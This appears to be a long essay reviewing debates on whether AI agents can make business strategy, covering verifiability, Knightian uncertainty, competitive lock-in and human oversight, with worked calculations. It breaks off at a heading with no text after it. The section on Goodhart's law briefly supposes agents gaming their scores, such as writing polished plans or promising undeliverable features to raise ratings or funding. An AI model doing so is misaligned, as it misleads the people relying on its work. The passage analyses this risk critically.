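Felipe Csaszar, a strategy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks AI can do strategy if somebody can score the results. In his essay for Chatterji and colleagues, he describes strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value. This takes foresight, the ability to predict which of several courses of action will turn out best. The company with the new product, for example, has to judge whether selling to hospitals will go better than selling to gyms, but it doesn't have to foresee its whole future.

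Csaszar expects firms to build systems in which language models are components, like transistors in a circuit. The rest of the system would search for options, draw on the firm's own data, and run experiments and simulations. He calls the image of a chief executive asking a chatbot for the firm's next move a caricature.

### Representation, search and aggregation

Csaszar starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited information, time and ability to calculate. Csaszar thinks strategy exists as a discipline because of these limits. He told Olenick (2026), in *At Michigan Ross, Training Students To Leverage Increased Cognition*, that strategy frameworks are "powerful oversimplifications", a phrase he borrowed from Bruce Henderson of the Boston Consulting Group.

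Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, divide the thinking behind a strategy into three operations. One of these, representation, means building a simple model of the problem and reading an answer from it. One popular model, Porter's Five Forces, sums up an industry by its rivals, possible entrants, substitutes, suppliers and buyers. It probably has only five forces because managers would struggle with many more. Software could handle more, so Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim imagine a system that collects every concept in the strategy literature, applies them all to existing analyst reports, and keeps those that predict how firms performed. Software could also switch easily from one representation to another. Merrill Lynch once rethought banking by asking how a bank would look if it were more like a supermarket, and a language model could ask the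 same question about a spa or a theme park.

Search means trying alternatives until one is good enough, and a machine that can write hundreds of proposals has an obvious advantage at this. Aggregation means combining several fallible judgments. A firm could ask a model to play a panel of customers or experts and then pool their answers.

Pooling scores helps more when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true value of the options, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. If ten judges err independently, their average score has a correlation of about 0.71 with the true value. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the correlation is 0.39, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.41. Ten characters played by one language model have all learned from the same text, so they probably share many mistakes.

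Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim expected the models of 2024 to speed up search, but also to propose ideas that cluster where training text is plentiful, which might leave firms crowded around familiar and mediocre strategies. They thought a much stronger AI could find opportunities that the best managers miss. Csaszar thus agrees with much of what Felin and McBride say about average ideas, but sees the problem as a weakness of particular models.

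### The missing score

Reinforcement learning depends on scores, which in chess come from winning and losing. A decision is verifiable to the degree that someone can score its quality credibly, repeatedly and soon. Csaszar argues that strategy has no equivalent of a win or a loss, and that this lack of verifiability holds AI back more than any shortage of intelligence does.

He asks strategy researchers to build three kinds of measurement. Performance benchmarks would have models predict events they cannot have read about, such as how a share price will react to an announcement or how a product launch will go. Comparative evaluations would have experts rate plans by machines and people for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Capability assessments would test for qualities one would want in a chief executive, including industry knowledge, attitude to risk and causal reasoning.

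Only performance benchmarks compare a judgment with what happened. Expert ratings can repeat a plan's mistakes, and they may also credit a machine with work that a person did. Michigan Ross' *What Leaders Need to Know About Strategy in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which Csaszar and his co-authors deleted everything from real business plans except the opening paragraph on the problem, then had ChatGPT write the rest. The resulting plans scored slightly higher than the originals, but the entrepreneurs had already found the problem to solve.

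Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde built a benchmark from 30 live Kickstarter fundraising campaigns in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026). The best model put about 79% of pairs of campaigns in the right order.

Csaszar also offers five propositions for others to test.

| Proposition | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid advantage | People with AI beat people without it on strategic tasks with verifiable outcomes | People do as well alone |
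| Process differentiation | Firms that build their decision processes around AI gain a lasting lead, although everyone can buy the tools | The lead disappears as rivals catch up |
| Learning acceleration | Organizations with AI foresight tools reallocate resources better under uncertainty and outperform competitors | They move resources more often but no more profitably |
| Deliberation premium | Several agents that debate and filter options beat a single prompt | One prompt does as well |
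| Computational search | Systems that generate, score and search on a large scale find options that human teams systematically overlook | The extra options are no better than those people found |

The hybrid proposition is easy to satisfy because it compares the combination only with people. When Csaszar and colleagues merged the best human ranking of the Kickstarter campaigns with the best model's, the result beat the human ranking but was worse than the model's alone. The propositions about whole firms are difficult to test because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Well-run firms may adopt it sooner, so adopters could perform better even if AI didn't help them. Computational search matters most for Knightian uncertainty because it concerns options that nobody had listed.

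Csaszar told Michigan Ross that the easiest decisions to automate are those with plenty of past data, on which a firm can check how the AI would have done. Most of these are decisions under risk. Benchmarks could extend the range somewhat, because they can pool thousands of launches by different companies, whereas one company gets only one result from its launch. Knight doubted that anyone would act on figures from such loosely similar cases, but if a model predicts new launches much better than chance, the loose similarity was informative. Even then, the next launch may not resemble the ones in the benchmark.

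### Recombination and the fallible expert

Karim Lakhani thinks critics compare AI with an idealized strategist. In his essay for Chatterji and colleagues, he argues that executives seldom reason formally from causes and instead make a series of judgments from flawed and incomplete information. He also argues that most innovation combines existing knowledge in new ways, and he has pointed out how much the Wright brothers owed to earlier research. In his view, a system trained on the past therefore has the right raw material and can go through it much faster than people can.

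Lakhani would therefore compare AI with human experts, who make many mistakes. In a study from his laboratory, experienced dentists examining X-rays missed about 49% of the disease present, and he gives their false-positive rate as 31%. It is fair to ask why we accept these error rates from dentists if we would reject a machine that had them.

This is the right comparison, but it requires knowing who was correct. The researchers could count the dentists' errors because they had a diagnosis to check them against. Nobody has an error rate for directors who approve unprecedented factories, so a company cannot tell whether an agent would do better. To address this, Lakhani proposes a series of tournaments like those the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the prisoner's dilemma. People, people with AI, and eventually agents alone would tackle the same strategic problems.

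Lakhani also reports a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, did 40% better on tasks within its abilities and 20% worse on tasks beyond them. Newer models can do far more, but a user still has to know whether a task is within the model's abilities.

### Learning only from the past

Csaszar answers the charge that AI looks backward by arguing that people, too, learn only from past experience. If learning from the past ruled out new ideas, the Wright brothers could not have had any. This reply doesn't show that a machine can learn as much from the same past as a person can. To support that claim, Csaszar relies on brute-force exploration of combinations, agents that challenge one another's assumptions, and hybrids that join language models to other predictive models.

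He also argues that a machine need not think like a person to perform well. Dishwashers don't clean plates the way people do, and airplanes don't flap their wings. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim add an example from speech recognition, where Fred Jelinek, who directed IBM's work, said that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. Perhaps machines can likewise do without the theories of strategy that people need. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim leave this open, since a theory may be the most efficient way to design experiments even for a machine.

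The results in all these examples are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a plate is clean, and Jelinek's team could compare a transcript with what the speaker had said. A firm that can check an answer has little need to know how a machine reached it. Before a launch, however, the firm can check very little, so it has more use for a theory.

### What search adds to a rough evaluator

Csaszar notes that programs reached superhuman play in chess and Go by combining a fairly rough evaluator with an enormous search. An evaluator is any person, model or test that scores options before someone chooses. He expects the same combination to work in strategy, where a system could generate and score millions of pairings of business models with markets.

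A short calculation gives an idea of how much a rough evaluator can achieve. Suppose that a company generates *N* product ideas, whose true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Measure each value in standard deviations above or below the average idea, and put the evaluator's scores on the same scale. Let *r* be the correlation between score and true value. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, an idea with score *s* has an expected true value of *r* × *s*. The company picks the idea with the highest score, so

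expected gain = *r* × (expected maximum of *N* draws).

| Ideas generated | Expected maximum | Gain if *r* = 0.5 | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 0.1 | Gain if *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0 |

An evaluator with a correlation of 0.3 is poor by most standards. But when it chooses from 1,000 ideas, its pick is on average 0.97 standard deviations better than a random choice, enough to beat about 83% of the ideas. This is the best argument for Csaszar's approach, which requires no exceptional insight and little theory.

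The calculation also shows that accuracy matters more than the number of ideas. If the average idea would lose $2 million, with a standard deviation of $5 million, an evaluator with a correlation of 0.3 must choose from seven ideas before its top choice can be expected to make money. At 0.1, it needs about 18,000. At zero, the top choice loses $2 million on average, however many ideas the company generates.

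IADS's *AI is revolutionising strategic decision-making* (2026), a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article, gives the example of screening thousands of acquisition targets instead of a shortlist. Screening 1,000 firms instead of 10 roughly doubles the gain if *r* stays at 0.3. But if the company knows much less about the additional firms and *r* falls to 0.1, the gain is 0.32, compared with 0.46 for the shortlist, so the company would do better to keep the shortlist.

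Something like this may have happened in medicine. The inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge scientific and technical gains. To explain this, Scannell and Bosley (2016) suggest in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that a laboratory can screen many more compounds and still become less productive if its tests get worse at predicting what will help patients.

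Chess programs get more from search than the formula suggests. When a program looks ten moves ahead, the rules determine exactly which positions can arise, and some of them, such as checkmates, are easy to judge. Searching further therefore makes the program's evaluation more accurate. No rules determine what competitors will do after a launch, so generating more business models increases *N* but not *r*.

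A firm would have to raise *r* by other means, such as the experiments and simulations in Csaszar's proposed systems. Csaszar and colleagues suggest building "market engines", which would simulate competition the way physics engines simulate the physical world for training robots. But a physics engine uses laws that physicists already know, while a market engine would need a causal theory of the market, which firms lack according to the theory-based view.

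### Accuracy on unfamiliar options

An evaluator that has learned from past products is probably more accurate about similar ones, so widening the search to less familiar products can lead to worse choices.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 ideas resemble past products, and that the evaluator's correlation for them is 0.3. The other 100 are new in kind, and the evaluator's scores for these contain no information and have one and a half times the spread. One of the new ideas will then get the top score about 78% of the time, and the expected gain is only about 0.23. Without the new ideas, the expected gain would have been 0.96.

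The standard correction moves each score towards the average in proportion to how unreliable the score is. Here, all 100 new ideas would get the average score, so the company would never choose one. It would avoid the loss by sticking to familiar options, which is what Felin expects AI to make firms do.

This changes if the evaluator is even slightly accurate about new ideas, which may vary more in value than familiar ones. If their true values have the same average but spread three times as widely, and the evaluator's scores correlate with those values at 0.2, the best-scoring of the 100 new ideas has an expected gain of 0.2 × 2.51 × 3, or about 1.5. The best-scoring of the 900 familiar ideas has a smaller expected gain. Much of the dispute between Csaszar and Felin is therefore about how strongly an evaluator's scores correlate with true value for options unlike past ones. Felin's argument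 implies that this correlation is close to zero, and Csaszar's programme requires it to be only modestly higher. Researchers can measure it, at least where results arrive within a reasonable time. The Kickstarter benchmark is a start, although Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that predicting whether a novel business model will succeed in an emerging industry may be harder.

Experience won't necessarily fix a bad evaluator. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a formal model in which firms' AI agents choose from large catalogs of business models and learn from the results. The agents become well calibrated about the options they choose, and the market settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nothing they observe contradicts their beliefs. For example, an agent may estimate that selling subscriptions would earn $1 million when it would really earn $5 million.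 If it keeps choosing a plan that earns the $3 million it predicted, it will never discover the error. To correct such errors, a firm has to try some options that its evaluator ranks low, and accept lower earnings from those that were ranked correctly.

### When the score becomes the target

Better scores would also bring a danger known as Goodhart's law. Once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop measuring what they cared about.

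Selection alone produces a mild version of this. In the calculation above, the top-scoring of 1,000 ideas averages a score of 3.24 but a true value of only 0.97. A company that takes the score at face value will expect too much from the idea, even though nobody has cheated.

Training a system to raise its score makes the problem worse. Suppose experts rate business plans, and each rating is the sum of the plan's quality and the polish of its writing. When people write the plans, quality and polish vary equally and independently, so ratings have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Now suppose a language model writes the plans and tries many styles, which triples the standard deviation of polish. The correlation falls to 0.32, although the experts rate exactly as before. The highest ratings now go mostly to the best-written plans, and further training on those ratings would teach the model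 to write better, with little effect on its strategies.

Of Csaszar's three kinds of measurement, expert ratings are the most vulnerable to this. Predictions are safer, because a forecaster who cannot influence an event can score well only by being right. But an agent that chooses actions can influence events. An agent scored on the share price reaction to an announcement may learn to propose announcements that please investors only briefly. One scored on the money raised on Kickstarter, which Csaszar and colleagues call an incomplete proxy for how well a venture does, may learn to promise features the company can't deliver.

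Slower scores are harder to game in this way, because customers eventually discover what they have bought, but they give a system far fewer results to learn from. One compromise is to train on a fast score and regularly check it against a slow one. For example, a company could let an agent use advance orders to choose among products, then measure what share of each product's buyers still use it a year later. If products with more advance orders no longer keep a larger share of their buyers, the company should stop using advance orders as the target.

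## The case that some uncertainty defeats people and machines alike

Felin thinks people can do something that machines cannot, and Csaszar thinks machines could do it if somebody tracked their results. Other researchers think the limit is partly that some facts about the future don't exist yet when a company has to decide, so neither its directors nor an agent can discover them.

*Are the Futures Computable* (Townsend, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) divides Knightian uncertainty in entrepreneurship into four linked problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. The company with the new product faces all four. The paper accepts that AI predicts well, but argues that its value to entrepreneurs depends on how far it can cope with these problems, and that no computation can provide a shortcut through parts of them.

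### Ignorance and indeterminism

Actor ignorance means not knowing things that may already be true. For instance, a company may not know that a rival has applied for a patent on the same product, because patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months. More data removes this ignorance if the data exist and the company can get them. Agents are well suited to such searches, and Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, expect AI to help people by scanning the environment, suggesting options and modeling scenarios. More computing helps less, since an agent might guess a rival's plans from its job advertisements but cannot calculate the text of a secret application.

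Practical indeterminism means that present facts do not determine the outcome in any way a forecaster could use. Suppose two equally good products start with one customer each, and every new customer copies an earlier one picked at random. Each product's market share eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A survey of a million people before the launch would not help predict that level, because nothing about the products decides it. Early sales would help, reducing the standard deviation of the final share from 29 percentage points before launch to about 12 after ten more customers and about 4 after a hundred.

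This example involves risk, though, because anyone who knows the copying rule can calculate the odds. It becomes Knightian if nobody knows how customers influence one another. A model may then learn something about the rule from past launches, but it can't learn from them which product will win.

Townsend and colleagues also argue that some of these problems are computationally irreducible, which means nobody can find the result without working through every step. An astronomer can put a date into a formula and get a planet's position without calculating the days in between. An irreducible market would have no such formula, so a perfect simulation would have to follow every buyer through every purchase.

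In *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, Walczak quotes Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that nobody has yet found anything non-computable in the universe. Walczak disagrees, but even if Hassabis were right, that wouldn't refute Townsend and colleagues, because a process can be computable and still have no shortcut. A better reply is iohanngrig's point, in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, that irreducibility applies to some processes and not others. Nobody has shown that it applies to every question about a market. The path of each molecule in a gas is very complicated, yet the pressure follows a simple law. Similarly, a company choosing between hospitals and gyms as customers only needs to know which will buy more.

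### Things nobody has invented yet

Agentic novelty means that people create possibilities nobody had listed. While the company prepares its launch, someone may invent a material that makes its product pointless. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the wheel to illustrate the difficulty: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

That is true of a detailed description of the wheel, but data can still show how often surprises happen. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Suppose a company has recorded 50 disruptions to past launches, and 10 of them were each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next disruption will be of a new kind is then about 10 in 50, or 20%, as long as disruptions keep arising in the same way.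 The company could use this estimate to justify keeping some cash in reserve, but not to work out what to prepare for.

When conditions change unexpectedly, having more data from before the change can make a forecast worse. Hunt, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Pivot, persist or perish*, argue that Bayesian updating helps entrepreneurs when information is incomplete but knowable, and can lead them to failure when conditions change unexpectedly. Suppose 30% of 10,000 sales calls succeeded before a new regulation cut the rate to 10%. After 100 more calls with 10 successes, an agent that pools all its data will estimate a success rate of 29.8%. With only 100 earlier calls, it would have estimated 20%. A Bayesian who allowed for the rate to change would adapt faster, so the mistake is in the assumptions rather than in updating itself, but she would first have to think of that possibility.

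In *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, a commentary on *Are the Futures Computable*, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) argue that AI should change how researchers understand the concept. One good reason to reconsider it is that if a model can find useful similarities among thousands of factory expansions, some of what counted as Knightian uncertainty in 1921 may now be risk. This reasoning applies best to actor ignorance, and much less to an invention that nobody has made or to rivals who are still deciding what to do.

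### Ten firms with one forecast

Competitive recursion arises because each firm's best choice depends on what its rivals will do, and their choices depend on what they expect it to do. A forecast that is right if one firm acts on it can therefore be wrong if several do.

Suppose a new market will bring in $20 million a year, split equally among the firms that enter, and each entrant spends $5 million a year. A model correctly forecasts that a firm entering alone will make a profit of $15 million a year.

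| Firms that enter | Income per firm | Profit per firm | Profit of all entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $4 million | −$1 million | −$5 million |
| 10 | $2 million | −$3 million | −$30 million |

If ten firms use the model and all enter, each loses $3 million. More data about customers would not prevent this, because the forecast of what customers will spend was correct. The model also can't fix the problem by advising all ten to stay out, since any one of them could then make $15 million by entering.

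The model could instead make a separate random draw for each firm, recommending entry with a probability of about 40%. No firm could then expect to do better by ignoring the advice, but each firm's expected profit would be zero. Five or more firms would still enter, and lose money, about 36% of the time. Calculating these odds also requires knowing how many firms are considering the market, what their costs are and what advice they are getting. Without that information, the company again faces Knightian uncertainty.

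Mistakes also cost more when firms use the same model. If ten firms judge a market independently and each has a 20% chance of entering, they make a combined $7.9 million on average. If they all follow one model, with a 20% chance that all ten enter, they lose a combined $6 million on average. Each firm is equally likely to enter in both cases, but firms that decide independently rarely all enter together.

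Firms can avoid some of this trouble by watching one another. Once three have publicly signed leases, a fourth can see that it would only break even. Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. If a model predicts that one charging plug will become the standard and ten manufacturers adopt it because of the forecast, the prediction may be right even if another plug was better.

### Comfortable lock-in

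Firms can keep making inferior choices even when their agents predict well. In the market that Neshenko and Ryall model in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, agents learn only from the choices they make, so they may never discover better ones.

Neshenko and Ryall illustrate this with two firms that can each produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the firms' combined output. If both produce 22.5 units, the price is 55 and each earns about 1,013. If only one firm raised its output to 30, it would earn 1,125 and the other would earn 844. If both produced 30, each would earn 900.

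Both agents initially believe that low output will earn them about 840 and medium output about 780. They choose low output, and the good results confirm their choice. Neither discovers that it could gain by producing more, so customers keep paying 55 instead of the 40 they would pay if both firms produced 30. The outcome resembles price-fixing, although the agents never communicated with or threatened each other. The firms benefit from their agents' ignorance, since both would earn less if both increased output.

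An outsider might not notice the lock-in, because a firm can keep launching new products while its business model stays the same. Its managers could add a new business model to the agent's list, but may have good reasons not to. Suppose a search for one has a 50% chance of success. Success would save $2 million a year, worth $40 million at a discount factor of 0.95, but would also disrupt the market for two years. The managers put an 80% chance on the market becoming comfortable again, and a 20% chance on fierce competition that costs them as much as they had hoped to gain. By Neshenko and Ryall's formula, the expected benefit is

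0.5 × 0.95² × (0.8 − 0.2) × $40 million,

or about $10.8 million. If the search and any retaliation by rivals cost $3 million, and the present business is worth $100 million, the total expected cost is

$3 million + 0.5 × (1 − 0.95²) × $100 million,

or about $7.9 million, so the managers should search. If the present business is worth $200 million, the cost rises to about $12.8 million and they should leave it alone. The better the agent has done, the less reason they have to disturb it.

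The model makes the agents' task easier by assuming that the relation between choices and results never changes and that each agent's list of theories includes the true one. Lock-in can therefore happen even without the changing, unforeseeable world that Townsend and colleagues describe. Neshenko and Ryall also assume that only people can recognize that the list of business models is incomplete and expand it, though they leave open whether this advantage will last. Their model therefore assumes rather than shows that people are needed. They also note that lock-in happens in purely human organizations. Managers who learn only from what they have tried may invest too little in improving how their firm works.

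### How evolution handles surprises

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning has a more general weakness, because it usually looks for the best solution to a fixed problem. In what they call "anticipate-and-train", developers collect the situations they can anticipate, train one system to handle them, and release it into a world that keeps changing.

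Reinforcement learning shows what this leaves out. The usual goal is to maximize the expected value of

*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …,

where each *R* is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so the training largely ignores disasters that far ahead. Training also usually divides experience into separate episodes. A robot may learn to finish each task slightly faster by wearing out its motors, because every new episode starts with a fresh robot.

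Evolution instead follows what Lehman and colleagues call "diversify-and-filter". Organisms vary, some varieties survive whatever happens, and their descendants vary again. The survivors' adaptations also create new problems for other species. The process doesn't require a list of possible surprises. Zebra mussels evolved in Europe, but they spread rapidly and outcompeted native species when ships carried them to North America's Great Lakes in the late 1980s.

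For a plant, variety among its seeds can matter more than a higher average yield. In a simple example, each seed that sprouts produces four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed survives either way. One year in five is bad. If every seed sprouts, their number multiplies by 3.2 a year on average, but one bad year kills them all, so the population has only about a 1% chance of surviving 20 years. If half stay dormant, the number multiplies by 2.5 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones. The average falls to 2.1, but the population survives and typically grows by about 81% a year. A system trained to maximize the expected number of seeds would make them all sprout. Dormancy protects the plant whether the bad year comes from drought, fire or an insect that nobody has seen before.

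Releasing many copies of one system removes this protection. Lehman and colleagues give the example of hundreds of self-driving cars that all fail on the same day in the same rare weather. Ten companies that each have an independent 10% chance of a disastrous launch will almost never all fail together. If they all rely on one model with a blind spot, they may all fail together 10% of the time, even though each company's own risk is still 10%.

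Evolution is a flawed guide because it achieves robustness by letting most of its experiments die. People notice the mussels that took over the Great Lakes, but not the animals that died in the ships' ballast tanks. Even long success doesn't guarantee survival. Lehman and colleagues mention the trilobites, which flourished for more than 200 million years and then went extinct after better-adapted predators appeared. An industry may survive because a few of its firms happened to make the right bet, but this doesn't tell a company which bet to make. The company can still use part of evolution's method by running several small launches instead of one large one, if it can survive most of them failing.

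The contrast with machine learning is also less sharp than it seems. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) finds close parallels between machine learning and the standard twentieth-century theory of evolution, since both describe adaptation as a gradual accumulation of small changes. Lehman and colleagues themselves say that nothing prevents developers from using diversify-and-filter. They suggest training many different solutions and discarding those that fail unusual tests, and they say a language model could help invent these tests.

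They also have to explain why language models already work in so many situations that nobody planned for. They answer that the training data are broad enough to make most requests resemble something familiar, but that models still fail at really new tasks. One of their examples is ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to require skills with little support in training data. But already in January 2025, they had to add that the puzzles had stumped language models only "until recently", so failing one unfamiliar test is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Their point about many identical copies is more durable, because it applies however capable each copy is.

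### The same seven toothbrushes

Firms that use the same AI tools may become more alike before any surprise arrives. Jay Barney, David Wingate and Barclay Burns argue in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that a lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to one firm and hard to imitate. They think AI is valuable but neither unique nor hard to imitate, because algorithms spread quickly, skilled people change jobs and smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Even private data will protect a firm less as models need fewer examples to learn.

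In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney gives the example of asking AI for seven toothbrush innovations, where "your list of seven is the same as my list of seven." He and his co-authors say that "residual heterogeneity", a firm's ability to create something that others with the same tools cannot, remains valuable. Barney and Reeves add that AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to create one, but may increase the value of an advantage that rivals can't use AI to copy.

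The argument works best for firms that ask the same model the same question. A toothbrush maker that gives its agent ten years of complaints from dentists should get a different list, and Barney accepts that firms can set themselves apart by how they use AI. Csaszar expects such differences in process to last. The historical comparison is also too sweeping. Barney, Wingate and Burns include chip factories among the technologies that no longer give any organization an advantage, yet only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

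Scientific research provides some evidence of narrowing on a large scale. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists.

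These figures don't show that AI caused all of the differences. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, and AI is easiest to use on questions that already have plenty of data. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* reports that research may narrow towards such questions. Zhao's *AI has supercharged scientists* (2026) also explains that the study counts every type of AI back to early machine learning, not just language models, so it provides little evidence about agents that can order experiments and collect their own data.

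A 4.63% narrowing may also be acceptable if scientists answer many more questions. It would be more serious if the abandoned topics were the ones most likely to produce surprises, and a count of topics can't show whether they were. In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, the research group of James Evans, who co-wrote the study, attributes the problem to incentives that reward scientists for improving what they already know. The group wants AI that looks for surprises and gives scientists new ways to observe and experiment, rather than only helping them think faster about existing data.

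## The case for leaving problem framing and commitment to people

Even when nobody can foresee an invention or a rival's next move, somebody has to decide what a company is trying to achieve and whether to risk its money. Some researchers would keep these two jobs for people and give machines much of the work in between, such as gathering evidence, listing options and estimating results. Three essays in Chatterji and colleagues, by Mari Sako of the University of Oxford, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman and the sociologist James Evans, defend versions of this view. The journal issue containing their debate also opens with a table in which people keep framing and commitment at every level of strategic reasoning.

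Some of their reasons depend on the weaknesses of current models. Others would still apply if a model could forecast perfectly.

### Whether a machine can decide and whether it should

Sako compares strategists with doctors, auditors and lawyers, who diagnose a problem, infer what it means and then treat it. In an acquisition, advisers collect the target's financial records (diagnosis), apply what they know about finance (inference) and recommend how to structure the deal (treatment). Sako thinks software can take over much of the diagnosis and inference. Treatment is harder to automate because it has to suit a particular situation and draws on know-how that experts can't fully write down.

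Somebody also has to frame the problem first. Sako points out that real work, unlike an exam, does not supply the problem. A company with falling sales might ask an agent for better advertisements when customers are leaving because the product breaks. The agent could then search thousands of advertisements without getting closer to a solution.

Her point about know-how is her weakest, because reinforcement learning can pick up methods that nobody has written down if somebody can score the results. Machines may also be able to learn how to find a better description of the problem. An agent that reads every customer complaint might notice the breakages before the directors do.

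Better forecasts cannot always settle which goal to choose. Suppose one plan earns $2 million for certain, while another has a 10% chance of earning $30 million and otherwise loses $1 million. The second has a slightly higher expected value, at $2.1 million. An investor with fifty other companies might prefer it, while a founder who could not survive the loss might not, even if they agreed on these odds.

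Sako separates whether AI can make strategic decisions from whether it should. She doubts that many people would find automated strategy morally repugnant, so the case for keeping people in charge needs another basis. Aaron Chatterji, who was chief economist of OpenAI when the debate appeared, argues that a human must be accountable for whether the strategy succeeds. An agent has no savings to lose and cannot repay investors, so people bear the loss whether a person or an agent decides. That gives them a good claim to make the decision, though they could also choose to delegate it to an agent.

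### Goals that change during the work

Hullman objects to simply telling the agent which goal to pursue, because people often work out what they want while developing a strategy, as they ask questions and see the answers.

For example, a company might ask an agent to find the most profitable customers for a subscription. The agent discovers that these are people who forget to cancel. The directors may then realize that they want customers who use the product, which they had not thought to specify. If they saw only the final recommendation, to sell annual plans to busy professionals, they might approve it without learning that it relied on customers forgetting to cancel. Hullman therefore wants people to stay involved enough to understand the assumptions made at each step.

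She also cites tests in which models were easily distracted by irrelevant details, or could define a concept but not apply it. In others, models were good at finding a fact buried in a long text but surprisingly bad at noticing that something was missing. This weakness would matter a great deal under unawareness. Most of these tests date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may do much better, but her argument about goals doesn't depend on the test results.

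Checking every step is impractical when an agent takes thousands, and someone who must approve them all will probably stop reading. It would be more realistic to have the agent stop whenever it has to choose between things the company might value, such as profit and customer satisfaction. However, the agent may not always recognize such choices.

### Showing the disagreement

Evans objects to how AI presents advice. He cites research on reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers. These models learned to produce arguments between conflicting perspectives, and did so more on harder problems. Commercial systems then pick one answer and present it as a polished recommendation. Evans would rather they showed users the argument, much as a good management team keeps disagreeing about substance.

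Lai and colleagues (2025), a team that included Evans, tested this on people who judged whether unfamiliar information was true. As Evans describes the results in Chatterji and colleagues, people who received one credible-sounding recommendation tended to adopt it with little thought, and they felt confident but performed poorly. They did much better when the AI was openly biased, whether for or against their initial position, although their confidence fell. When two AIs argued from either side of their own view, people again performed better and also felt better calibrated. Evans does not give the size of these effects.

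The experiments support his claim that the presentation of advice matters, but the researchers knew which statements were true. Two advisers arguing about an unprecedented product may both be persuasive even if neither has useful information about demand. If a developer has told them to take opposite sides, their disagreement doesn't indicate how uncertain the outcome is. The argument would be more useful if each adviser had to name an observation that would change its conclusion, because the company could then look for it.

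### What happens when people use AI

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) tested whether a model helps people predict which business will succeed. They showed two Kickstarter pitches from 2023 to 348 people with experience of strategic decisions. One was for a water filter bottle, which raised its money, reached its backers on time and later sold in shops. The other was for a charging and storage device for power sockets, which failed on all three counts. Participants listed the pros and cons of each and picked the likely winner. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each pitch.

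| | No time limit, no AI | No time limit, with AI | Time limit, no AI | Time limit, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Categories covered, out of 20 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Picked the winner | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

With the chatbot, people considered more kinds of factors, such as costs and competitors, but in less detail. They also reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Their broader lists may therefore not reflect a broader understanding.

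The improvement in picking the winner was not statistically significant. Combining the two comparisons gives an estimated gain of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 17), so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit. It also used only one pair of start-ups, so a lucky guess about water bottles could be mistaken for foresight. Kanis and colleagues told the chatbot to use only information from the pitches so that it wouldn't invent facts, but this also kept it from drawing on what it knew about similar products.

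In an older experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 made Boston Consulting Group consultants worse at tasks beyond its abilities. The consultants were free to reject its advice, but having a person in charge did not prevent the harm. Lakhani calls this danger "falling asleep at the wheel".

### A system built to help people form theories

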